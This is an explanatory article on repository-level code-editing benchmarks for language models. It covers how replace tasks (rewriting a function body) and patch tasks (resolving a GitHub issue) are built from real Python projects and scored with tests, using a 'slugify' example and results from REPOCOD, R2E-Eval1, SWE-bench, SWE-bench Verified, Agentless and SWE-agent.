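# Repository-level code-editing benchmarks for language models: replacing function bodies and producing patches

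## What the replace and patch tasks ask a model to do

Repository-level code-editing benchmarks use fixed sets of tasks from real software projects to measure how well language models write and change code. Most of these benchmarks use Python projects, and their tasks take two main forms. In a replace task, the body of one function in a project is removed and the model writes a new one. In a patch task, the model is given a whole project and a description of a problem or a wanted feature, and it has to produce whatever code changes are needed. In both cases, an attempt is scored by running the project's own tests.

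### The programming terms

A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and the record of every change to them. Each entry in that record is a commit, a saved set of changes, and anyone can return the repository to its state at an earlier commit. Benchmark builders use this to restore a project to the point just before its developers fixed a particular bug. On GitHub, a site that hosts many projects, users report bugs and request features by opening an issue, a titled note with a discussion beneath it. A developer who has written a fix proposes it in a pull request, a set of commits that the project's maintainers can review and merge into the main code.

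A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and usually returns a result. Here is a small one, of the kind that websites use to turn the title "Hello World" into the address ending `hello-world`:

```python
def slugify(text, sep="-"):
    """Return text in lower case with its words joined by sep."""
    return sep.join(text.lower().split(" "))
```

The first line is the signature, which gives the function's name and inputs (`sep` is a hyphen unless the caller chooses something else). The last line is the body, the code that runs when the function is called; real bodies are often dozens of lines long. Between them is the docstring, a description in ordinary language. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), which sets out Python's docstring conventions, recommends that it summarise what the function does and cover its arguments, return value, side effects and exceptions where these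 apply. Python does not enforce this, and many functions have a vague docstring or none.

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a function with chosen inputs and checks the result. Benchmark builders usually put each project in a container, an isolated software environment with its own copies of the Python version and libraries the project needs, so that tests run the same way on any machine. A program called the evaluation harness applies the model's edit to a clean copy of the repository and runs the tests. The isolation is also a security measure, because the harness runs model-written code that nobody has checked.

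### Why self-contained functions stopped being enough

The replace task descends from the older, simpler task in HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand so that the solutions would not already be in public code. Each problem has a signature, a docstring, a reference body and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The model receives the signature and docstring and writes the body. One of the easier problems calls for a list with every element increased by 1, and the whole answer is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

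Chen and colleagues ran the answers against tests instead of comparing them with the reference text, because programmers can write the same correct function in many ways. They also found that wrong answers often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Replace and patch benchmarks also use tests to judge answers.

Codex, the OpenAI model presented in the 2021 paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, while the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. By 2024, models were solving over 90% of such self-contained problems, according to *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced REPOCOD, a benchmark of replace tasks. When the best models all score this high, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation.

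A more serious problem than saturation was that HumanEval's functions are unlike most functions in real projects. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, call a function standalone if it uses nothing beyond Python's built-in functions and standard libraries. In the 100 most popular GitHub projects in Python and the 100 most popular in Java, they found that more than 70% of functions were not standalone because they relied on third-party packages or on code elsewhere in the same class, file or project. *DevEval* (2024) gives a similar share, 73.8% across 500 projects, and notes that all of HumanEval's functions are standalone. Liang and colleagues count a function as self-contained even if it uses public third-party packages, and still cite a self-contained share of only 27%.

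The `slugify` function above is standalone, which is why it fits on three lines. In a real package it might call a helper, say `strip_accents`, from another file. A model that had not seen that file would have to guess that the helper exists, what inputs it takes and what it returns for an empty string. Yu and colleagues tested CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and ChatGPT, and all three did substantially better on standalone functions than on the rest. Those models are long out of date, so the size of that gap is a poor guide to the gap today. But most functions in real projects are not standalone, and a benchmark of standalone functions leaves them out.

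HumanEval also starts from an empty body, whereas most programming work changes existing code. By most estimates, maintenance accounts for more than half of a program's lifetime cost. It typically begins with a request, and a programmer then reads the existing code, changes it and retests it. People also ask language models to do this kind of work. Cassano, Li and colleagues (*Can It Edit?*, 2023) found 4,188 conversations containing code in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and in 831 of them, about a fifth, the user wanted existing code changed. The share is probably higher in tools built for programmers, because users of general chatbots have to paste their code in. Chi, Chen and colleagues (*EDIT-Bench*, 2025) describe instructed editing as an increasingly common use of coding assistants that few benchmarks test directly.

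Both papers introduce benchmarks to fill this gap. Cassano and colleagues wrote 105 problems that each give the model about 40 lines of code and an instruction to change them. Chi and colleagues collected 540 problems from real use, including the code the user had highlighted and the cursor position. Of the 40 models they tested in 2025, only one scored above 60%. Both benchmarks test editing, but they show the model roughly where to make the change, which a maintainer working from a user's complaint often has to find first.

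### One function, two tasks

The replace task uses the same form as HumanEval but applies it to a real project. The patch task instead puts the model in the position of the project's maintainer. The `slugify` function has a bug, so it can serve as an example for both tasks.

The fault lies in how Python's `split` method cuts up text. A thread on Python's discussion forum, *Str.split*, describes its two behaviours: with an explicit separator, two separators in a row produce an empty string between them, while with no separator any run of spaces counts as one. So `"a  b".split(" ")`, with two spaces, gives `["a", "", "b"]`, and joining those pieces with hyphens gives `a--b`. Deleting the argument cures it:

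```python
    return sep.join(text.lower().split())
```

If the developers made this change in a pull request and added a test for it, a benchmark builder could make either kind of task from the project.

For the replace task, the builder removes the body of `slugify` from the fixed repository. The model receives the signature, the docstring, the rest of the file and perhaps other parts of the repository, and writes a body. The harness inserts that body and runs the tests that exercise the function. The model gets no information about the earlier bug and doesn't need any to complete the task.

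The result then depends heavily on the one-line docstring. It refers to "words", and an empty string is not a word, so a careful programmer would write `split()`. Writing `split(" ")` would reproduce the original bug and fail the new test. If the docstring had been only "Make a slug from text", either version would have been a reasonable interpretation. *DevEval* warns that the comments in real projects are often too short and vague to generate code from, so some failures on replace tasks may be due to the description rather than the model.

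For the patch task the builder takes the repository as it stood before the fix, bug included. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, the benchmark that established this format, pair the repository with the text of the original GitHub issue. Here the issue might read:

> Some of our page addresses have two hyphens in a row. The post "Spring  Sale" ended up at /posts/spring--sale.

The complaint mentions neither `slugify` nor `split`, and its author does not seem to have noticed the extra space in the title. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, divides the work of resolving such a report into five stages: understanding the report, gathering relevant material from the repository, locating the code to change, writing the patch, and checking it. Here the model has to suspect the extra space, search for the code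 that builds page addresses, follow it to `slugify`, and see what `split(" ")` does there. This is quick in a toy package, but the projects in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files, not counting tests.

Having found the cause, the model must still choose where to act. It could tidy up post titles before they ever reach `slugify`. That would answer the complaint as written, but it would leave the fault in place for every other page that uses the function, and it would fail a test that calls `slugify` directly on text with repeated spaces. The harness runs two kinds of test on the result:

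```python
# fail-to-pass
def test_repeated_spaces():
    assert slugify("a  b") == "a-b"

# pass-to-pass
def test_custom_separator():
    assert slugify("Hello World", sep="_") == "hello_world"
```

A fail-to-pass test fails on the starting code and passes once the reference solution, the developers' own change, is applied. It checks that the problem is fixed. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after that change, and it checks that existing behavior still works. Suppose the model rewrote the body as `return "-".join(text.lower().split())`. The double hyphens would disappear and the first test would pass, but the function would now ignore `sep`, so it would return `hello-world` in the second test, which would fail. A patch task counts as solved only when all the required tests of both kinds pass.

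According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study of a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the model receives the repository before the fix and the text of the issue. It does not see the developers' patch or the tests that came with it. The pass-to-pass tests are less strictly hidden, since they come from the project's existing test suite and a model that can run commands can often run them.

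*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance of the patch task as a triple (*D*, *C*, *T*) of issue description, codebase and tests. A method *M* receives *D* and *C*, may explore the software environment *E*, and returns a patch *P* = *M*(*D*, *C*, *E*). The harness applies *P* to *C*, runs *T* on the modified code, and records 1 for success or 0 for failure. The replace task fits the same notation, except that *D* is only a signature and a docstring, and *P* may fill in only the missing function body.

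| | Replace task | Patch task |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the job | Signature and docstring of `slugify` | A user's complaint about double hyphens |
| Code the model can draw on | The surrounding file, sometimes more of the repository | The whole repository, bug included |
| Place of the change | Given | Left to find |
| Intended behaviour | Stated in the docstring, well or badly | Left to infer from the complaint and the code |
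| Extent of the change | One function body | Left to decide; may span several files |
| Also left to find | Which project code the new body should call | The cause of the problem, and what else depends on the code |

Both tasks therefore require a model to write code that fits its surroundings, but the patch task also requires it to diagnose the problem and find the code to change. A model could write an excellent `slugify` on request and still fail the patch version because it never opened the right file. A model could also pass the patch task and fail the replace task, because the patch task leaves the old function body in view, and deleting one argument from a nearly correct line can be easier than writing a long function from its description.

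### What papers call the two formats

The two formats have no settled names. Papers usually call the replace format function-level code generation, as Yu and colleagues do, or repository-level code generation, as Liang and colleagues do. They usually call the patch format issue resolution, or a variant such as "issue solving" in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025). *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, treats issue resolution as a separate research area and criticises earlier surveys for covering it only as part of neighbouring areas such as repository-level code generation. The term "repository-level" doesn't distinguish the formats, since papers use it for both.

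Issues also include feature requests, performance problems and other maintenance work as well as bugs, and some researchers prefer to keep these separate. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks for issue resolution, where fixes dominate, from benchmarks for feature implementation. FEA-Bench, one of the latter, takes its tasks from pull requests that add new functions or classes. A hidden test can only call a new function if the model has given it the name and inputs that the test expects, so FEA-Bench supplies signatures and docstrings as hints. This resembles a replace task, but the answer is still a set of changes to the repository rather than a single function body.

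## Replacing a function body: how the tasks are built and what they test

GitHub's engineers were using replace tasks by 2022, before the academic benchmarks described below came out. They needed a quick way to judge changes to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. Eddie Aftandilian, a researcher on the Copilot team, explained the method in SE Radio's *Episode 533 Eddie Aftandilian on GitHub Copilot* (2022). The team took public GitHub projects, tried to install their dependencies, and ran their tests. If a project's tests passed and exercised its functions well, the team deleted the body of one function, had Copilot write a replacement, and ran the tests again.

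The team used these tests to screen new OpenAI models and new ways of building Copilot's prompts before trying them on live users. Aftandilian added that the team did not want Copilot to reproduce the deleted code exactly, because that would suggest the model had memorised it. They preferred a somewhat different body that behaved the same way on the tests.

Two former Copilot engineers, John Berryman and Shawn Simister, discussed this period in a talk listed as Maven's *How Evals Made GitHub Copilot Happen* (2025). ZenML's *Building Robust Evaluation Systems for GitHub Copilot*, which appears to summarise that talk, gives the team's rules for selecting functions. A function needed a docstring, at least one unit test and a minimum share of its lines covered by tests. It also had to be fairly short, because long functions were too hard for early Copilot. The team used only Python and JavaScript,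 where tests are easy to run. GitHub has since described another kind of offline test, in which its engineers break about 100 working repositories and a model has to get the tests passing again.

### From a repository to a set of tasks

Academic researchers have built public versions of the replace task since 2023. RepoEval, released that year, includes a few hundred function bodies from six repositories. CoderEval, by Yu and colleagues, has 230 functions in Python and 230 in Java. For DevEval, 13 developers annotated 1,825 functions from 115 repositories, recording what each function should do and which other project code it relies on. Most of the later sets are also in Python, though MRG-Bench (2025) covers Java and Go as well.

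The first step in building these tasks is to find repositories whose tests run. For *R2E*, Jain, Shetty and colleagues (2024) collected Python repositories with at least 40 GitHub stars and installed 429 of them, some partly by hand. The resulting container exceeded 400 gigabytes. They also used keywords to exclude functions that need a GPU or a cloud service, since a test machine may have neither.

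The builder then has to match tests to functions. A coverage tool helps by recording which lines of code run during each test. If the last line of `slugify` runs during `test_custom_separator`, that test is a candidate for checking a new `slugify`.

But a test can cover a function without checking its output. Suppose another test loads a blog page and checks only that the page isn't blank. It runs `slugify`, but it would probably pass whatever `slugify` returned. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *REPOST* that a test with no checks can still reach 100% coverage.

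The builders of RealCode, a set of 802 Python tasks, replaced each function's body with a placeholder. They kept the function only if its tests failed with the placeholder and passed with the original body (Chervyakov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025, *MERA Code*). Every RealCode task therefore has fail-to-pass tests, as a patch task does, but the builders caused the failure themselves by removing the function's body.

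Most builders also drop functions that have no docstring, since the model would have little information about what the function should do. Jain and colleagues also dropped functions that call nothing else in their repository, because they wanted to test how models use existing code. These filters left 9,825 candidate functions, of which only 246 became tasks in their benchmark, R2E-Eval1. Some candidates lacked working tests or had poor test coverage, and in a final manual check the researchers removed functions with odd corner cases that a simple docstring could not describe. Functions that pass this selection are better documented and better tested than most, and probably more predictable, so a score on them is weak evidence of how a model would do on the messier code that the filters removed.

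With the function chosen, the builder takes out the body. The placeholder below is the one in *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), a collection of training tasks for coding agents (models that can open files and run commands for themselves):

```python
def slugify(text, sep="-"):
    """Return text in lower case with its words joined by sep."""
    pass  # TODO: Implement this function
```

The model writes a function body, and the harness inserts it in the gap and runs the linked tests. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt.

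The insertion step can affect the score. In *RealCode*, Zadorozhny, Levichev and colleagues give an example prompt, in Russian, telling the model that its answer will be inserted directly after the existing code and must follow Python's indentation. Indentation is part of Python's syntax, so a badly indented body fails even if its logic is correct. Java has no such rule, so RealCode's Java counterpart offers a comparison. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same on both, with 41.8% in Python and 41.6% in Java. Some weaker models did far worse in Python. Seed-Coder-8B scored 10.6% against 30.5% in Java, and Mixtral-8x22B 18.0% against 36.6%. Formatting is probably part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it, because the two sets contain different functions. Chervyakov and colleagues also warn that problems with parsing answers and following instructions can affect accuracy.

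### What the model gets to see

A new body usually has to fit code outside the function, and a whole repository is often too large for a prompt, so someone has to choose what to include. Aftandilian told SE Radio that adding snippets from the programmer's other open files made quite a large difference to Copilot's performance.

RealCode gives the model only the code that comes before the function's body in the same file, including imports and any helpers defined there. If `slugify` needed the helper `strip_accents` from another file, the model would see at most the helper's name in an import line.

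Liang and colleagues released the REPOCOD benchmark in 2024. It has 980 functions from 11 popular projects in areas such as data science, scientific computing and web development. More than half of the functions need other project code, either from the same file or from elsewhere in the repository. The original function bodies average 332 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), roughly three times the average in R2E-Eval1. Their average cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code, is 9.

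One option was to show the model the rest of the function's file. The other two searched the repository for useful code and put the best matches in the prompt. Sparse retrieval looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a separate model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the closest matches. For `slugify`, a sparse search would favour functions that mention "lower case" or "joined". A dense search might also find one described as "make a title safe for a web address", which shares almost no words with the docstring.

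None of the ten models that Liang and colleagues tested reached 30%. The project's leaderboard, on Purdue University's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, now lists 12 models. GPT-4o is first with 27.4%, using sparse retrieval, DeepSeek-V2.5 is second with 27.0%, using the current file, and the third-place model scores 20.0%. For comparison, GPT-4o passes 92.7% of HumanEval, according to *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

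The leaderboard gives one setting for each model, presumably its best. That setting was the current file for six models, sparse retrieval for three and dense retrieval for three. The current file may have done well partly because some functions need nothing from outside it. It also shows the imports, the naming conventions and often several similar functions, while a search can return code that looks relevant but isn't.

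On R2E-Eval1, Jain and colleagues instead compared two prompts. One gave the model only the definitions of the functions and variables that the original body used. The other added the rest of the file and other files, up to 6,000 tokens. For most models, the two scores were within one percentage point of each other, but the models didn't solve quite the same problems with each prompt (the correlation was 0.48). A short prompt keeps the model's attention on the relevant functions, while a longer one often includes existing calls to those functions, which the model can copy.

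Both conditions rely on information from the original function body, which doesn't exist yet when a programmer asks an assistant to write the function. If a prompt contains `strip_accents` and little else, that is a strong hint that the answer should call it. Xie and colleagues chose the context for their benchmark, RepoST-Eval, in the same way. Scores on these two sets therefore measure how well a model uses the right helpers once it has them. REPOCOD's retrieval settings also test whether the search can find those helpers, but the model doesn't control the search.

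*Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation* (2024) criticises the common practice of taking context from the latest version of a project. That version may include code written after the target function that reveals how it works, and it may no longer include code that the original author relied on.

*Hybrid-Gym* avoids the choice by giving an agent the whole repository in a container to explore. The prompt still names the function and its file. An agent could read `strip_accents`, call it on a few strings and check the results, which removes much of the guesswork that made the single-prompt version hard.

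### Where the tests come from

REPOCOD and RealCode use the tests that the projects' developers wrote. REPOCOD has an average of 314 tests per task, and many of these probably reach the function only through other code. A test of the blog page, for example, may catch a new `slugify` that works by itself but breaks the page. But few projects have tests this thorough, which Jain and colleagues give as their reason for generating tests instead.

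Their method is to compare the new function with the original. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the original function and the code it depends on, and asked it to write a set of inputs and whatever setup the function needs. The harness runs both versions on the same inputs and checks that the results match. For `slugify` such a test might look like this:

```python
def test_against_original():
    for text in ["Hello World", "a  b", ""]:
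        assert slugify(text) == original_slugify(text)
```

The model that writes the test doesn't have to predict the correct outputs, because the original function supplies them. For functions that depend only on their own file, 35% of GPT-4 Turbo's tests worked when it had to predict the outputs as well, and 52% worked when the original function supplied them. For functions that depend on other files, the figures were 31% and 35%. Some tests need elaborate setup. For a function that indexes folders of radio signal recordings, the test creates a temporary directory, fills it with made-up files, runs both versions of the function on it and compares the size and position they report for each recording.

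The weakness of this method is that it treats the original function as correct even when it has a bug. Suppose the builder had taken `slugify` from before the developers fixed it. The original would turn `"a  b"` into `a--b`, and a model that wrote the correct version would fail the test above. A developer's test suite from the same date would most likely not have tested double spaces, so both versions would have passed. Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model rewrite each docstring to match what the function does and then checking the tasks by hand.

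Xie and colleagues also compare the new function with the original, but they move the function out of its repository first. A language model copies the function and the project code it calls into a separate script, changing as little as possible. If the function calls an outside service, the script includes a fake version that returns made-up replies. The model under test still gets its context from the real repository, and only the testing happens in the script. They compared the structure of each copied function with the original and threw out the 18% of cases where the two differed. They also required the tests to run every branch of the function.

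The separate script makes it unnecessary to install a whole project when one function needs only a package or two. Xie and colleagues started with 200 randomly chosen repositories and built 296 tasks from 99 of them, without setting up any repository by hand. But the script leaves out the code that calls the function, so it won't reveal when a new body passes the tests but gives wrong results on an input that only the rest of the project produces. R2E-Eval1 has much the same gap, because its tests call the function directly.

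| | REPOCOD | RealCode | R2E-Eval1 | RepoST-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 980 | 802 | 246 | 296 |
| Repositories | 11 | 95 | 137 | 99 |
| Source of tests | Developers | Developers | Generated, run in the repository | Generated, run in a separate script |
| Average tests per task | 314 | Not stated | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| Context | Current file or search results | Code before the body | Code the original relies on, with or without more of the repository | Code the original relies on |
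| Best early score | 27.4% (GPT-4o) | 41.8% (GPT-4.1) | About 50% (GPT-4) | 39.5% (GPT-4o) |

The scores in the last row are not comparable across benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 27.4% on REPOCOD, 32.4% on RealCode and 39.5% on RepoST-Eval, but the benchmarks differ in the length of the functions, the context in the prompts, and the number and kind of tests. It's hard to say how much each difference affected the scores.

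### How much depends on the docstring

Xie and colleagues checked whether people could solve their tasks by giving 27 of them to nine computer science students, who saw the same context as the models. The students solved 22. They failed some because they did not know the libraries, and others because they could not tell what the function was supposed to do.

The researchers then varied the docstrings in the tasks whose functions had them. GPT-4o solved 39.6% of these tasks with the docstring removed and 42.4% with the developers' docstring, so the original docstrings barely helped. It solved 61.0% with docstrings it had written after being given the function. GPT-4o-mini went from 39.0% with the developers' docstrings to 55.9% with the new ones.

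This effect is larger than any in the context comparisons above, but part of it may arise because the new docstrings reveal the solution. They averaged 131 tokens, against 37 for the originals, and the average function in RepoST-Eval is only 103 tokens long. A description longer than the code can easily spell out the code step by step. The rewritten docstrings in R2E-Eval1 may have the same problem, since the model that wrote them could see the tests and examples of the function's inputs and outputs. This may be one reason GPT-4 did as well as it did there.

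The better docstrings also widened the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 3.4 points to 5.1. Xie and colleagues suggest that an unclear task can make a strong model fail as easily as a weak one, in which case vague docstrings hide some of the difference between models.

### Old scores and newer uses

These scores describe models from 2025 and earlier. As of February 2026, REPOCOD's leaderboard had no model newer than 2024. Researchers still use the benchmark, but not always to compare models. *ProjAgent*, published in July 2026, uses REPOCOD to compare ways of finding context, and runs the competing methods on the same 2024 model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Using one model is sensible for comparing search methods, but it doesn't show how the best models of 2026 would score. REPOCOD's finding that no model scored above 30% may not hold for current models.

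Most of the early scores also come from models that had one attempt and could not run code. When Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4o the error messages from its failed attempts and let it try again, its score on RepoST-Eval rose from 39.5% to 53.7% after three rounds. Jain and colleagues similarly gave GPT-4 error messages for R2E-Eval1 problems it had failed, and it solved a third of those problems within five rounds. Asking the models to plan before writing had not helped. The repair figures are somewhat inflated, at least in R2E, because the error messages came from the same tests that decided the score, and a programmer asking for a new function seldom has a finished set of tests for it. Still, an agent that can run code would probably do better on these tasks than the single-attempt scores suggest.

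### What a pass is evidence of

A pass is good evidence that the new body matches its description on the inputs tested and runs within the project. It is also some evidence that the model can work with the project's own code. For example, the function that indexes radio recordings has to return objects of a type defined in another file, and a model that misunderstands that type will fail. Jain and colleagues found that such failures were common. Even GPT-4 passed the wrong inputs to complicated helpers or misjudged what they would return, and all the models did worse as the number of helpers rose.

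A model could pass every test without using those helpers. Jain and colleagues also saw models rewrite a function that was already in the prompt instead of calling it. In `slugify`, a model could write its own accent-stripping code instead of calling `strip_accents`. The project would then have two versions of the same logic, and a later fix to one would not fix the other.

A pass also doesn't show that a model can change a function together with the code that calls it, or that it can find the code to change, since even *Hybrid-Gym*'s agents get the file path. The developers' tests or the original function also settle the desired behaviour in advance. A maintainer of the blog might ask whether `slugify` should strip punctuation, or what it should do with a title entirely in Chinese. In a replace task, the tests either fix the answer in advance or don't check it, so a pass can't show whether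 the model would have made a sensible decision.

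## Producing a patch: how tasks are built from pull requests and what they test

A benchmark builder can make a replace task from almost any well-tested function. A patch task also needs a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Merged pull requests often supply both, along with tests, because developers tend to link the issue they are fixing and add a test for it. Jimenez and colleagues used pull requests to build SWE-bench in 2023, and many later patch benchmarks reuse their method or their tasks.

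### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Work on SWE-bench started with the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, because popular projects tend to have better tests and documentation. The benchmark draws on 12 projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. The 12 projects had 93,139 pull requests in total.

A pull request became a candidate if the project's maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed a file with a word like "test" in its path, which meant the developers had probably written a test for the fix. A script checked for resolved issues by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, description and commit messages. About one pull request in eight met all three conditions, which left 11,407 candidates.

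A script then split each candidate into hidden tests, which were the changes to test files, and a reference solution, which was all the other changes. In the `slugify` example, `test_repeated_spaces` would go into the hidden tests and the corrected `split()` into the reference solution.

Running the tests took more manual work, because old code often needs old versions of Python and its libraries. The team read the projects' installation guides and set up an environment for each release. For every candidate, their software restored the repository to the commit before the pull request, installed it, added the new tests and ran them. It then applied the reference solution and ran the tests again. The team kept a candidate only if every step worked and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, a fifth of the candidates.

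They also discarded tasks whose tests needed a function or class that did not exist before the fix, since a model could not predict its name from the issue. This makes the tasks fairer but removes many new features, which are often added as new functions.

Django supplied 850 tasks, 37% of the total, while the smaller web framework Flask supplied 11 from more than 2,400 pull requests. A model's overall score on SWE-bench therefore depends heavily on how well it handles the Django tasks.

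### What the model sees and what stays hidden

The model gets the repository as it stood before the fix, along with the title and text of the issue (195 words on average). If the pull request resolved several issues, the model gets the title and text of each. It does not get the reference solution, the new tests or the list of tests that must pass. The dataset also stores comments that people wrote before the developers' first commit, since these may contain hints, but Jimenez and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

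Three-fifths of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The harness also runs a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. These come only from the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break code elsewhere in the project without failing a test.

### The 2023 experiments

For each task, the first models tested on SWE-bench received a single prompt with the issue and some of the project's files, and had to write the whole patch in one answer. They could not search the repository or run code. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, far more than any of these models could process at once, so it mattered which files the prompt included.

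Jimenez and colleagues chose the files either by sparse retrieval, with the issue as the query, or by taking the files that the developers had edited (the "oracle" setting). The oracle setting is less realistic, because an engineer starting on an issue may not know which files need changing. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks with retrieved files and 4.8% with the developers' files.

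Part of the gap arose because the search often missed files that needed editing. In prompts of up to 27,000 tokens, it found all the edited files for about 40% of the tasks and none of them for almost half. Longer prompts included more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% at 13,000 tokens to 1.22% at 50,000. The extra code seems to have caused the drop. When the researchers cut the files the developers had edited down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, the model's score rose to 5.9%.

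Even then Claude 2 failed 94% of the tasks, so finding the right place was not its only problem. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a heading was formatted wrongly when a particular setting was on. SWE-Llama, an open model the researchers trained for this work, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off caught the mistake. A patch to `slugify` that ignored `sep` would fail in much the same way.

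These results are too old to indicate what current models can do, but they still show how much the choice of files can affect a score.

### How OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024, the best agents could solve 20% of SWE-bench, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI used the benchmark to track how well its models could work without supervision, and its staff noticed that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in the pull request, which the model never sees.

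OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately judged whether each task's issue was clear enough and whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, rating the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated either problem 2 or 3, or if the task had any other major fault.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct code. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening, which left about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these. It kept as many as possible of the tasks that the developers expected to take more than an hour and picked the rest at random.

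GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the new set is easier. The developers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with more than 90% of the tasks in Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

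The strict rule probably also removed some tasks that were merely unclear. A maintainer can ask the person who reported a bug what they meant, or work it out from knowing the project. SWE-bench Verified does little to test this skill of interpreting unclear issues, because it includes only issues that three outsiders found clear enough.

### What the 500 tasks contain

Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, concluded that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple bug fixes in well-known projects. They cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

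OpenAI's developers rated 39% of the tasks as taking under 15 minutes and another 52% as taking between 15 minutes and an hour. They rated only three tasks as taking more than four hours. The reference solutions changed more lines in tasks rated as longer, with an average of 5 lines for the quickest group, 14 for the next and 50 for tasks of one to four hours.

The estimated times may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers complete four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the projects well. But a "15-minute fix" probably means 15 minutes for someone who already knows the code.

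Django accounts for nearly half of Verified, and the five largest projects account for over 80%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models have probably seen many of the fixes in training. Brand and Denain also estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A high score is good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in familiar Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a feature or work in a company's private code.

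### Finding the place, writing the change and checking it

*PatchPilot* (2025), which presents a system for this kind of task, divides the work into localisation (finding the code to change), generation (writing the change) and validation (checking the result). In a fixed pipeline, programmers decide the order of the steps in advance, whereas in an agent, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

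Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested Agentless, the best-known fixed pipeline, with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. The SWE-bench team had released this set of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes to make testing cheaper.

Agentless narrows the search in stages. The model first sees the issue and a list of the project's folders and files, and picks out suspicious files by name. A dense search adds files whose code resembles the issue. The model then sees an outline of the top three files, with the headers of their functions and classes but not the bodies. For the blog, the outline would include the line `def slugify(text, sep="-")`, and a complaint about page addresses might be enough for the model to choose it. Finally, the model reads the full code of the functions it chose and marks the places to edit. It does this step four times because its answers vary.

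The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of places, and Agentless has to submit one of the 40. Agentless discards those that break more existing tests than the others do. The model also writes a test that tries to reproduce the reported bug, and Agentless keeps the patches that pass it. If several remain, it picks the one that appears most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

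Xia and colleagues measured how many tasks were still on track after each stage:

| Stage | Share of the 300 tasks |
|---|---|
| The chosen files include the right ones | 82% |
| The chosen functions and classes include the right ones | 58% |
| The four sets of places, taken together, cover the right code | 56% |
| At least one of the 40 patches solves the task | 42% |
| The submitted patch solves the task | 32% |

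The biggest loss comes from finding the code to edit, particularly in the step from files to functions. The figures somewhat overstate this loss, because only the code that the developers edited counts as right, and a bug can sometimes be fixed elsewhere. Another ten percentage points are lost in choosing among the patches. Using the model's own tests to help choose raised the number of solved tasks from 81 to 96, although the tests were unreliable. Of the 213 tests that reproduced a bug, only 94 passed once the developers' fix was applied.

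SWE-agent, an early agent, gives the model commands for searching the project, viewing up to 100 lines of a file at a time and editing code. In the blog project, the model could call `slugify` on a title with two spaces and see the double hyphen. If its first fix failed, it could go back and look elsewhere, which Agentless can't do because it never returns to an earlier stage.

SWE-agent solved 18.3% of SWE-bench Lite using GPT-4o, at an average cost of $2.53 per task, while Agentless solved 32% with the same model at $0.70 per task. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of models at the time. An agent could take 30 or 40 steps, and a model that misused a tool or relied on a misleading result early on would often base later steps on the mistake.

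Several commercial agents scored higher than Agentless, the best of them 43%, though their makers had not released the code and some used other models. The commercial agents did better than Agentless when an issue gave no clue about where to make the change, probably because they could search more freely. About half the issues in SWE-bench Lite identify the file to change, and 4.3% contain the exact fix. Brand and Denain regard suggested fixes as a normal part of bug reports rather than a flaw in the benchmark. That is fair, but a task that includes the fix is a poor test of whether a model can diagnose a bug.

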